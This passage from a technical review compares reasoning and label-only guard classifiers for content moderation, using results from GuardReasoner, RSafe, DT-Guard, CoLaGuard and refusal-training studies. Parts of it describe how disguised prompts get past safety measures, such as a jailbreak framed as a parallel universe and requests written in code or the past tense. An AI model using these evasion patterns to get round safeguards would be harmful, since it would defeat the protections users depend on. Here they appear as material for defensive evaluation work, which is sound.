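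The evidence for this is limited, however, because the pattern reversed when Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma-3-4B, a Google model. Rationales added 2.3 points on the standard benchmarks (80.7 to 83.0) but only 0.3 on custom policies (83.1 to 83.4). The reasoning version was much better at spotting prompt injections, which are attempts to insert unauthorised instructions into a model's input, but its F1 on the ban on tax advice fell from 87.4 to 74.5. The paper says the Llama trends persist in Gemma, "particularly on custom policy benchmarks", but its figures don't support this.

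On the standard benchmarks, models trained on one-sentence rationales, averaging about 15 tokens, did as well as those trained on the originals, which averaged about 300. With custom policies, shortening the rationales to one sentence lowered the Llama model's score by 2.4 points and raised Gemma's slightly. Reinforcement learning, which Zheng and colleagues use in place of a teacher, didn't help Sreedhar and colleagues. Their best attempt started from a model already trained on rationales and lowered that model's average F1 by 1.1%.

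In these comparisons, excluding T5, the effect of rationales on ordinary moderation is zero at 1.24 billion parameters, 2.3 points at 4 billion and 0.9 points at 8 billion. The effect shows no obvious trend with size, and the two studies use different training data, teachers and test sets.

### Do reasoning classifiers need fewer examples?

Sreedhar and colleagues also conclude that reasoning guard models are much more data-efficient. Their model trained on 5,000 examples with rationales matched the one trained on the full dataset with rationales and slightly beat the one trained on the full dataset with labels alone. Across random samples, average F1 was 74.6 with 500 examples, 78.0 with 1,000, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000, after which it levelled off. The Llama model scored 77.4 before fine-tuning, so training on 500 examples for the usual number of epochs made it worse. Training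 on one set of 500 examples for 50 epochs brought the score to 82.8.

The comparison lacks a label-only model trained on the same 5,000 examples, so the flat curve has two possible explanations. A few thousand examples may be enough because rationales carry so much information, or because the benchmarks are so easy that examples of any kind would be enough.

Na's results lend some support to the second. LeanGuard scored 81.43 when trained on a quarter of the GuardReasoner data, about 32,000 examples, within 1.5 points of its score when trained on all of it. Its learning curve rises steeply and then flattens. But 32,000 is more than six times 5,000, and the two studies used different models and test sets, so LeanGuard's curve doesn't refute the claim.

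*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* reports comparable figures for CoLaGuard, the model that compresses its rationales into internal steps. Its F1 for harmful responses rose by 1.97 points when the training data grew from 8,000 to 30,000 examples, and by a further 0.19 when it grew to 127,000. For harmful prompts, the gains were 0.53 and 1.12. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives an average F1 of about 81.9 with 8,000 examples, compared with 83.8 with all of them. So a model trained on rationales did keep improving well past 5,000 examples, though slowly. This study has no label-only model trained on the same data either.

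Even if the claim is right, needing fewer examples doesn't necessarily mean less work, because the rationales also have to be produced. Sreedhar and colleagues needed a very large teacher model and several rounds of filtering to produce theirs. Na points out that when a policy changes, the developer must produce new rationales as well as new labels for the whole training set, whereas a label-only encoder needs only new labels. But a model that can read a new policy as part of its input may not need retraining. For the marketplace, the choice would depend on how often and how much its rule about medicines changes.

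### Eighteen tasks beyond moderation

Rationales could matter more in kinds of classification other than moderation. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B with and without rationales on 18 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, sentiment and topic, paraphrase, logical inference, word meaning and pronoun reference. For each dataset, they built a training set of 20,000 examples with rationales from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, keeping only the rationales that led to the correct answer. At test time, the model answered each question ten times and the researchers took the most common answer, a procedure that usually favours models that reason.

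Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. The largest gains were in mathematics, where accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four datasets. Two sets of school science questions showed smaller gains. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the gain was 50.9 points. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, rationales lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. Tuning the learning rate and number of epochs reduced that drop to 4.7 points, so about half of it came from poorly chosen settings. A comparison of models trained from the same base may therefore be unreliable if it uses a single set of hyperparameters.

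Zhu and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the task decides whether rationales help. They measured difficulty in several ways, including the accuracy of the label-only model, and fitted a straight line:

gain in accuracy ≈ 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy.

(The paper prints a plus sign, which must be an error, since it would predict gains of at least 67 points on every task.) The line crosses zero at a label-only accuracy of about 84%, so rationales should help below that accuracy and hurt above it. Longer rationales from LLaMA-2 before any training also predicted larger gains, but the length of GPT-3.5's rationales did not predict the gain.

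Part of this relationship comes from how the gain is calculated. It is the reasoning model's accuracy minus the label-only accuracy, so a high label-only score lowers the gain and leaves less room for improvement. Difficulty is also mixed up with the type of task, because the maths problems are the ones that need a sequence of calculations, each depending on the last, and theory predicts that written steps matter most there. A moderation decision may be hard for other reasons, such as a vague rule or new slang, and the line fitted by Zhu and colleagues does not show that a rationale would help in those cases.

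The researchers then examined 100 cases in which the reasoning model was wrong and the label-only model was right. In 57% the rationale was illogical, in 18% it was sensible but missed the point, and in 23% it only restated the question. In the remaining 2% the label contradicted the reasoning. These cases show ways that rationales fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often rationales fail overall because the sample includes only cases the reasoning model got wrong.

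Two of the published examples are relevant to keyword matching. One is a news item about the computer company Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference. The rationale focused on corporate decisions and led to the label "Business", where the correct label was "Science/Technology". The other is the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" The rationale was that the question was about a position and therefore about an "Entity", but the dataset's label is "Human Beings". The first rationale seems to have followed surface cues. But both official labels are debatable, and a model trained only on labels may do better simply because it learns the annotators' conventions, while a rationale is based on the ordinary meaning of the words. The same problem could arise in a marketplace whose moderators have unwritten habits.

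To test whether the extra text itself caused the harm, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales for three tasks with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of the label-only models, so the harm came from the rationales' content. Yet GPT-4o judged only one of 360 training rationales unhelpful, and a human reviewer overruled that judgement. Rationales that look reasonable and end in the right answer can evidently still teach a 7-billion-parameter model to reason badly on new inputs.

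Rationales improved calibration more than accuracy. Training on labels tends to make models overconfident, and rationales reduced that overconfidence on 12 of the 18 datasets. The improvement in calibration had a correlation of 0.97 with the change in accuracy, and was largest in mathematics, where the label-only models were often confidently wrong.

The main caveat is that LLaMA-2-7B came out in July 2023, before developers began training models extensively on reasoning. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on six datasets with three other student models, and with rationales from two newer teachers. Rationales still hurt performance on some tasks, but those student models also date from 2023. A current model of the same size would probably write better rationales, but it would also start with much higher label-only accuracy, so it isn't clear whether training on rationales would compare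 better or worse with training on labels alone. Newer work shows that the effect depends on the base model. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a phishing study, training on rationales helped a Mistral model and hurt a Gemma one.

### Rationales as a training signal

The comparisons so far have mostly been between models that write rationales at inference and models that don't. Some designs use rationales only during training, which makes it possible to separate what a model learns from rationales and what it gains by writing them. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* does this with a two-prefix method. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) reports that this method often makes training more stable than putting the rationale after the label does.

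The last two rows of the Llama table come from a model trained in a similar way. Half its training examples had rationales, and a marker indicated whether the model should write one. When it gave only labels, it scored 84.7 on the standard benchmarks, against 83.2 for the model trained without rationales. Writing the rationale didn't improve that score, but it added 1.3 points on custom policies. With Gemma, training with rationales added 0.9 points on the standard benchmarks, and writing them added another 1.4. These differences are small and appear to come from single training runs, but they suggest that a model trained with rationales keeps some of their benefit when it gives only labels.

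*DT-Guard* reports a less encouraging result from a much larger dataset. Its developers, at Ant Group, trained Qwen3-4B on 811,897 examples. Another model, GLM-5.1, wrote the rationales. The developers varied the share of training examples with rationales and always tested the model without them.

| Training examples that had rationales | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| All | 82.8 |
| A random half | 84.0 |
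| All borderline cases and half of the rest | 86.0 |

Training with rationales on every example lowered the score by 2.8 points. The paper attributes this to a format mismatch, since the model was trained to write rationales but tested without them. More than half of the loss on prompts came from HarmBench, where F1 fell from 99.5 to 80.5. This looks more like a specific failure than a general decline in judgement. On OpenAI Moderation, F1 rose from 76.8 to 81.3, consistent with the gain Sreedhar and colleagues found on that benchmark.

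A half-and-half mixture helped in Sreedhar and colleagues' study but hurt in *DT-Guard*, perhaps because of the marker. Sreedhar and colleagues used it to tell their model which kind of output to give. *DT-Guard* mentions no such signal, so its model may have had to guess. If so, the worse result has more to do with the training format than with the value of the reasoning.

Giving rationales to all the borderline cases produced the best mixture, but it beat using no rationales by only 0.4 points, and *DT-Guard* reports no repeated runs. Two further stages, both with rationales, raised the score by 1.8 points to 87.8. One was extra training on examples the model kept getting wrong, and the other was preference training on examples it got right only some of the time. The developers didn't try these stages with labels alone, so the gain could come entirely from concentrating on hard examples.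 DT-Guard also names the user's intent and the category of harm before it gives the safety label, so it isn't a pure label-only classifier. Adding the intent label alone raised the score by 0.5 points, slightly more than the borderline rationales did.

CoLaGuard replaces the whole written rationale with six internal steps. In each one, the model feeds its last internal state back in as input, blended with a weighted average of the words it was most likely to write next. Training starts with an ordinary reasoning model, built on Llama 3.1 8B and the GuardReasoner data, and each later stage replaces one more step of the rationale with an internal step. The final model averaged 83.78 F1 on detecting harmful prompts and responses, against 83.77 for a GuardReasoner of the same size without preference training. It took 342 milliseconds per query, compared with 4,408 for GuardReasoner.

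How much time a developer saves by dropping the rationales depends heavily on the set-up. The last comparison above showed a 13-fold difference, and Llama Guard 3 was about 40 times faster than GuardReasoner on the same hardware. But when Sreedhar and colleagues processed many queries together on eight processors, full rationales made a query take only 2.7 times as long.

The CoLaGuard results show that a model doesn't need to write out a rationale in use, at least on these benchmarks, but it is harder to say whether it needs the reasoning. When the researchers cut the internal steps from six to none, F1 fell to 80.92. It was 82.31 with two steps and 82.43 with four. The steps therefore matter to this model, but it had learned to answer after six, so the test doesn't show how a model trained without them would perform. The zero-step version still beat Llama Guard 3 by 5.37 points, which the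 paper credits to training on rationales. However, Llama Guard 3 learned from different data, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3. Na's tie between the two Llama-3.2-1B models suggests that the labels in the GuardReasoner data could account for most of the gain.

Rationales may also help in ways unrelated to the reasoning they contain. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Across six datasets and three ratings, adding explanations lowered the test loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct rating less probability, in all 18 cases. But some random sequences of words from the explanations' vocabulary also helped. Shah and colleagues think the extra text acts as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting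 its training labels too closely. Their label-only models often began to overfit after the first epoch, while the models trained with explanations did not.

Lower loss doesn't always mean more correct labels, because a model can reduce its loss just by becoming less overconfident. That would agree with what Zhu and colleagues found about calibration. A guard model could therefore also improve after training on rationales without learning anything about how to apply a rule. Shuffling the rationales between training examples, so that each message came with an argument about some other message, would help separate the two effects. Neither *DT-Guard* nor the studies by Na and by Sreedhar and colleagues include that control.

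## Results by task type and by tolerated false alarms

Many current models can answer with or without written reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes without training anything. This comparison measures what the reasoning adds when the model classifies, but not how well the same model would have done if trained on labels alone.

### Topics, sarcasm and emotions

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested four small and five large models on five datasets. Two tasks are objective: sorting news stories by topic and questions by the type of answer they need. The other three are subjective: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is ironic and whether a tweet is sarcastic. The models had no training on these tasks, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

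They compared seven strategies. In the baseline, the model gives only a label. The next simplest strategy adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A third samples several rationales and takes the most common label. "Tree of thoughts" explores several partial arguments and pursues the most promising, while "graph of thoughts" can also merge them. "Bagging of cues" combines the labels based on separate short observations. Long reasoning gives the model up to 2,048 tokens instead of the usual 512.

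The table averages the published macro F1 scores of the five large models for five of the strategies.

| Task | Label only | Step by step | Majority of several rationales | Tree of thoughts | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| Question type | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 87.8 |
| Film reviews | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 94.9 |
| Irony | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
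| Sarcasm | 62.8 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Guo and colleagues say large models typically gain 1 to 3 points from step-by-step reasoning and majority voting. That seems a little high, since the average gains over all five tasks are 0.5 and 1.0 points. The effect also varied a lot between models. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 3.6 points and lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's by 1.4.

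Tree of thoughts made results much worse on the objective tasks. The score of GPT-4o-mini, one of the small models, fell from 82.8 to 48.0 on news topics. In one published error, the label of a story about wireless internet kiosks in the Indian state of Kerala changed from the correct "Sci/Tech" to "World". But reasoning can change the labels of similar inputs in opposite directions. It changed the label of "What is the deepest lake in the US?" from "Entity" to the correct "Location", and the label of a question about a US river from "Location" to "Entity".

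The paper concludes that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks. Among the large models, this is clear only for long reasoning on irony and sarcasm, and even there Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max got worse on both. The biggest gains came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on sarcasm rose from 32.0% without reasoning to 67.7% with tree of thoughts. Random guessing would get 50%, so without reasoning the model was probably giving one label far too often. Much of the gain may therefore come from a better balance between the two labels, which a different cut-off might also have achieved.

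Labelled examples sometimes helped more than reasoning. On news topics, Qwen3-8B scored 78.3 when it gave only a label and saw no examples. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised the score to 86.0, while adding step-by-step reasoning instead raised it to 83.9.

Reasoning also uses more tokens. For GPT-5.2, the average run took about 82,000 tokens with labels only and 170,000 with step-by-step reasoning, which lowered the average score by 0.2 points. Long reasoning took 299,000 tokens and added 1.7 points, while majority voting took 1.06 million and added only 0.4. With Qwen3-8B, majority voting used about eight times as many tokens as labels alone. Tree of thoughts used about 30 times as many and scored well below majority voting.

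Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested whether the number of possible labels changes the effect of reasoning. They used film reviews with two labels, Amazon reviews with five and social media comments with 27 emotion labels. In seven of their 12 comparisons, they switched reasoning on and off in a single model. In the other five, they compared a reasoning model with the separate model it was built from, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each prompt contained between 0 and 50 labelled examples.

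The table shows the change in F1, in points, when reasoning is used. The last two columns average the published results for the seven models whose reasoning can be switched on or off.

| Number of labels | All 12 comparisons, all prompts | Switch only, no examples | Switch only, best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | −3.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| 27 | +2.0 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

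The first column shows a steady gradient, but the loss on two-label sentiment nearly disappears when reasoning is compared within the same model. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 19.9 points on film reviews, comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which differ in more than whether they reason before answering. Both scored 99.3 with the best number of examples. A few failed runs may also distort the first column. On film reviews, every label-only model scored at least 94.8 without examples, yet the average over all prompts was 91.5, so some prompts must have produced very poor results. The benefit for classifying 27 emotions is more convincing because it appears in all three columns.

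Huang and Wang attribute the pattern to over-deliberation. A reasoning model often searches a clearly positive review for something negative, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally chooses the wrong label as a result. The same scrutiny helps it distinguish "disappointment" from "sadness". This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how often over-deliberation occurred. The number of labels is also only a rough proxy for difficulty. The marketplace rule about medicines has two labels, but its three conditions may require distinctions as fine as those between emotions.

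### Recall when false alarms must be rare

F1 and accuracy both depend on where the cut-off is. Chegini and colleagues studied how well models detect unsafe prompts or responses, and "hallucinations", when a service tolerates very few false alarms. Hallucinations here means answers that the supplied documents don't support. They tested ordinary language models without extra training, models built to reason, and models tuned for one of the tasks. The tuned safety model was Llama-3-8B, trained for three epochs on the GuardReasoner data with rationales. The tuned hallucination detectors were two existing Lynx models.

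In both modes, the score comes from the model's probabilities for the two labels as the next word. In the mode without reasoning, the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, up to where the label belongs, so any difference between the modes comes from the text before the label.

| Model and task | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives without |
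|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Across both tasks, the paper gives 19 such pairs of averages. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 and lowered recall at 1% false positives in all 19. At its default cut-off of 0.5, the tuned safety model with reasoning flags 76.9% of unsafe texts but also 15.3% of safe ones, more than most services could accept. At a looser limit of 5% false positives, its recall is still lower with reasoning (46.0%) than without (62.6%).

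Some datasets don't follow the averages. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B had 70.6% recall at 1% false positives with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it flagged 2.4% of the correct answers at the default cut-off, so tightening the limit to 1% reduced its recall only slightly. Reasoning can therefore work under a strict limit when it makes false alarms rare.

### Why confident errors are so costly

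With reasoning, most of the tuned safety model's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for texts it misclassified. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. For example, the harmless message whose "unsafe" probability rose from 9% to 99% with reasoning ended with a score like that of a real violation.

Chegini and colleagues found the same climb when they averaged over many false positives. Part of the climb comes from selection, since a harmless text counts as a false positive only if its score ends above 0.5, but selection doesn't explain why the averages came close to 1.

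Extreme scores reduce recall at a strict cut-off only when some harmless inputs rank near the top.

Suppose the marketplace tests a classifier on 100 ordinary messages and 10 illegal offers of medicine. A false-alarm limit of 1% allows the classifier to flag one ordinary message. These invented scores show how reasoning could improve accuracy while reducing recall.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
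|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 10 illegal offers | 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.44, 0.41, 0.37, 0.22 | 0.998, 0.996, 0.993, 0.991, 0.990, 0.988, 0.985, 0.980, 0.970, 0.020 |
| Ordinary messages that score above 0.5 | 0.70, 0.63, 0.61, 0.57, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.997, 0.995, 0.994 |
| Errors at a cut-off of 0.5 | 4 missed offers, 6 false alarms | 1 missed offer, 3 false alarms |
| Accuracy at that cut-off | 91% | 96% |
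| Offers caught with one false alarm | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The reasoning classifier makes fewer mistakes, but they get some of its highest scores. Without reasoning, the cut-off can be set just above 0.63, and one ordinary message and five offers score above it. With reasoning, the cut-off has to be set just above 0.995, and seven offers that the classifier had correctly identified fall below it.

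Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gives even worse scores. With the prompt used for this test, QwQ-32B's stated scores gave an average recall at 1% false positives on the safety datasets of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Its label probabilities gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. On three of the nine datasets, the stated scores gave zero recall in both modes. Chegini and colleagues suggest this is because the model uses only a few distinct numbers. If it gives 95 to several harmless texts and to most of the harmful ones, no cut-off can catch those harmful texts without also flagging the harmless ones.

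### Does reasoning improve accuracy on the GuardReasoner data?

Na also measured recall at 1% false positives and found 44.8% for LeanGuard, the small label-only encoder, against 10.1% for the reasoning guard. The gap is in the same direction as the one in the tuned Llama model but, as with LeanGuard's F1 score, it can't all be attributed to reasoning. The label-only version of Llama-3.2-1B that Na trained would be a better control, but the paper reports recall at this threshold only for the encoder and the reasoning guard.

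The two studies seem to disagree on ordinary accuracy. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning added 3.7 percentage points, whereas Na found no gain in F1 with models trained on the same GuardReasoner data. The models differ in size (8 billion parameters versus 1.24 billion) and training (three epochs versus one). The test sets overlap but aren't identical, and Na's average includes a third task, detecting refusals.

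The most important difference is probably what "without reasoning" means. Na trained a separate model on labels alone. Chegini and colleagues took a model trained on rationales and made it answer without one, which is something it hadn't practised. Their own results suggest that this put it at a disadvantage:

| Llama model with 8 billion parameters | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning |
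|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| After tuning on rationales | 80.6% | 76.9% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.3 points before tuning and raised it by 3.7 points after. About half of this 6-point change came from the model becoming less accurate without reasoning. *DT-Guard* reported a similar loss when its model was trained on rationales and then had to answer without them.

The comparison also depends on the metric, because accuracy here assumes a cut-off of 0.5, which may suit one mode better than the other. Without reasoning, the tuned model was less accurate but ranked a random unsafe text above a random safe one more often (88.4% of the time, against 85.5% with reasoning). The contrast is sharpest on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered the ranking figure from 95.0% to 92.1%. Choosing the cut-off on separate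 data might remove much of the accuracy gain. F1 also depends on the cut-off, but a model trained to give labels directly is more likely to have a suitable default.

So the two results are compatible. The finding by Chegini and colleagues helps someone who already runs a reasoning guard decide whether to switch the reasoning off. Na's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to train on rationales at all, at least for small models. Size could still matter, though Sreedhar and colleagues, who did train a separate label-only model, found only a small gain on standard benchmarks at 8 billion parameters. Training Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner labels alone and scoring it both ways would do much to settle the question.

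### Getting a usable score from a reasoning classifier

The simplest remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. When many messages score about 0.99 with reasoning, the average ranks them almost entirely by their score without it. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone.

Chegini and colleagues say the combination consistently matches or beats the better mode, but their safety results include exceptions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the combined score had the best accuracy, 82.2%, while its recall at 1% false positives was 33.0%, compared with 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without. The combination still recovers most of the recall lost with reasoning, and the extra pass takes little compute because it produces only a label.

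Changing the prompt also helps. When the researchers told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. The model still did better overall without reasoning.

A more elaborate remedy is to train a second model to judge the first. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, did this at the security company CrowdStrike. Their classifier reads alerts from Windows computers and decides whether each is malicious or benign. Alerts often contain alarming terms that turn out to mean little. One alert was for "process injection", a technique for hiding malicious code, but according to the rationale, Windows had launched PowerPoint normally.

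The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 388,336 human-labelled alerts, first using its own successful rationales and then reinforcement learning. The model's rationale usually includes its verdict, so it assigns almost 100% probability to the label that follows, even when that label is wrong. The researchers therefore trained another copy of the Nvidia model as a "calibrator", which uses the alert, the rationale and the label to estimate the probability that the label is correct.

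Early in this work, the researchers used software to search for the best prompt. When the search optimised accuracy alone, it produced a prompt with rigid numerical rules, such as calling an alert benign if a measure of how common the program is reached 70. This prompt scored about 87.5% on validation data, but the researchers rejected it as brittle and chose one that encouraged broader reasoning, which scored 72.0%. After all the later training, the reasoning model reached 87.7%, barely more than the rejected prompt. The researchers don't report results for the numerical rules on later data, so they only assume that the rules are brittle.

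The final test used alerts from a later week. Khanna and colleagues set their cut-offs by precision. This differs from limiting false positives because precision also depends on how common each class is. Analysts were willing to close alerts automatically if 98% of those closed were benign, and to prioritise alerts if 99% of those prioritised were malicious. At the cut-offs chosen to meet these targets, the reasoning system found 64.8% of benign alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give labels directly. For malicious alerts, the figures were 53.0% and 34.7%.

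The first of these gains is much less impressive than it looks. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs on earlier data, and on the test week the reasoning system's precision for benign alerts fell to 90.8%, so about 9 in every 100 alerts it would have closed were malicious, when the target was 2. The direct model's precision stayed at 98.3%. With a looser cut-off, the direct model found 75.6% of benign alerts at 89.2% precision, so it may have been the better model at roughly equal precision. CrowdStrike's summary for customers, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, describes the gains as coming "at the same high precision", which is wrong for benign alerts.

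The gain on malicious alerts is better supported. The reasoning system's precision on these alerts was 98.9%, while the direct model found only 45.7% of them, even with a looser cut-off that reduced its precision to 98.1%.

Overall accuracy probably didn't improve. The reasoning model scored 82.6%. The paper doesn't report overall accuracy for the direct model, but it can be estimated. Judging by other models' scores, about 39% of a sample of 1,000 test alerts seem to have been benign. The direct model correctly labelled at least 75.6% of benign alerts and 88.6% of malicious ones, which gives an accuracy of at least 0.39 × 75.6% + 0.61 × 88.6% ≈ 83.5%.

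The calibrator needs training. An untrained one gave nearly every label the same confidence, about 0.73, and recall at the strict cut-off was zero. Khanna and colleagues credit the improvement to the trained calibrator's ability to check whether the rationale supports the label. But the direct model had no calibrator, so adding one might have helped just as much, even without a rationale to read. The study doesn't include the comparison that would test this, a calibrator trained on only the alerts and the direct model's labels.

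## Tests on unfamiliar and disguised inputs

Most of the benchmarks so far resemble the data the models trained on, so a model can score well on them by using a shortcut that worked in training. Inputs can break a shortcut in at least three ways, and each requires a different ability from the classifier.

| Change in the input | Marketplace example | What the classifier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New category | Training covered antibiotics, and people start selling weight-loss injections | Apply the rule to a product that no training example mentioned |
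| Disguised wording | A seller offers "the pink capsules dentists give you" | Work out what is for sale |
| Contrast pair | "I can sell you amoxicillin" becomes "I can't sell you amoxicillin" | Change the label although the keyword stays |

### RSafe with and without reasoning

Zheng and colleagues designed their guard model, RSafe, to handle new categories of harm and disguised prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three epochs on about 10,000 public examples, half harmful and half harmless. The data included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to discourage false alarms. Each input came with a list of 18 harm categories, and the model made four attempts at each example during reinforcement learning.

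They compared RSafe with two reduced versions, one that reasons but had no reinforcement learning and one that doesn't reason. The table gives F1.

| Test set | Reasoning, no reinforcement learning | No reasoning | RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Aegis | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
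| XSTest responses | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 |

OpenAI Moderation and XSTest are the most relevant test sets for unfamiliar inputs, because the paper's table of training data includes neither. Reasoning lowered F1 slightly on OpenAI Moderation and raised it a lot on XSTest.

The published accuracy figures help explain the XSTest gain. If a classifier gets a share E of all items wrong and has an F1 score of F, the share of items it correctly flags is

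F × E / (2 × (1 − F)).

Without reasoning, the model got 15.1% of the items wrong and correctly flagged about 6.8% of all items as harmful. RSafe got 3.0% wrong and correctly flagged about 6.7%. The two versions therefore caught almost the same number of harmful responses, and nearly all of RSafe's gain came from fewer false alarms. Since the harmless items in XSTest look alarming, this is fairly direct evidence that RSafe relies less on keywords than the version without reasoning.

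That version is a weak baseline, though. Llama Guard 3, which also gives only labels, scored 0.931 on the same test, and the label-only Llama model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained scored 0.879 on XSTest responses. A likely reason is the training method. Zheng and colleagues imply that the version without reasoning also went through reinforcement learning. When all four attempts at an example earn the same reward, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that example. This probably happens more often when the model writes only a label than when it writes a different rationale each time. Supervised training on the same 10,000 labels would be a fairer comparison, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one.

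The main test of generalisation used WildGuardTest, which was not used for training. It has 901 plain prompts and 788 adversarial ones, which disguise a request to get past safety measures. For example, one adversarial prompt asks for quotations denying climate change from a parallel universe where climate change is a fabrication. The table again gives F1.

| Model | Adversarial prompts | Plain prompts | All prompts |
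|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.609 | 0.872 | 0.772 |
| RSafe | 0.668 | 0.845 | 0.772 |
| RSafe with the test's own categories | 0.717 | 0.899 | 0.823 |

RSafe did better on the adversarial prompts and worse on the plain ones. Replacing its usual list of harms with WildGuardTest's categories improved both scores.

Neither this table nor the paper's appendices include the version without reasoning. The results suggest that RSafe as a whole handles disguised inputs fairly well, but they can't show whether reasoning is the cause, because LlamaGuard differs from it in base model, training data and categories. A model that reads a policy but outputs only a label might also improve when given the right policy.

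It is also unclear how new the categories were. RSafe's usual list includes "Privacy & PII" and "Misinformation & Manipulation". Yet the paper illustrates the benefit of the test's own list with two prompts, one about private information and the other about misleading information, and says the usual list lacked these harms. The improvement may therefore come from wording that matches the test more closely. A cleaner test would remove one category from both the training data and the list, then try both versions of the model on that category.

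The privacy example looks like keyword matching. The prompt asks for the home address of Clark Kent, who is Superman. Given the test's categories, RSafe flagged this as a request for private information, although its rationale described him as fictional. The paper counts this as a success. Given the usual list of categories, RSafe produced a rationale that contained no objection to the prompt, but the printed label is "unsafe". Either the label is a misprint or it didn't follow from the reasoning.

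### Shortcuts in refusal training

A chatbot faces a similar classification problem when it decides whether to refuse a request. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests with a short apology, a method called refusal training. Even with only 800 harmful examples, the model learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests reliably, but it often complied when they were written in code, phrased in the past tense or accompanied by a persuasive argument.

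Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts. They argue that an apology is so easy to learn that training does little to make the model use what it already knows about harm. When they plotted the model's internal representations, openly harmful requests formed a separate group, while disguised ones were mixed in with harmless requests.

They also sampled up to 128 answers to each request and counted an attack as a failure if any answer was safe. By this measure, the success rate of disguised attacks fell by an average of 60%, which they take as evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it consistently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that refused only 2% of the time would still refuse at least once in 128 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92.

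The researchers' remedy is close to training a reasoning classifier. A language model writes out its reasoning about each harmful request, following guidelines such as considering what the user intends. The researchers keep only the outputs that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal, then train the model to produce this reasoning without seeing the guidelines. They report that the trained model resisted unfamiliar attacks much better than one with ordinary refusal training.

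This result supports reasoning more directly than the WildGuardTest comparison does, because a bare apology is much like a bare label. But the guidelines also tell the model what to consider, and that extra information may account for part of the improvement. The model's reasoning also didn't always determine its answer. In early experiments, it scored the safety of each of its own steps but sometimes failed to refuse despite those scores, so the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to base the final answer on them.

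### Rules built into the classifier

A developer can also have a separate logical component do the deduction instead of the language model. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) uses existing classifiers to score a text for categories such as "self-harm" and "violence", then combines the scores using 52 rules. In 35 of these, a category implies "unsafe". The other 17 relate one category to another, such as "intent to self-harm implies self-harm".

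The component considers every possible combination of true and false for the categories and for "unsafe". Each combination receives a weight:

weight = (product of the classifiers' probabilities for those values) × exp(sum of the strengths of the rules it satisfies).

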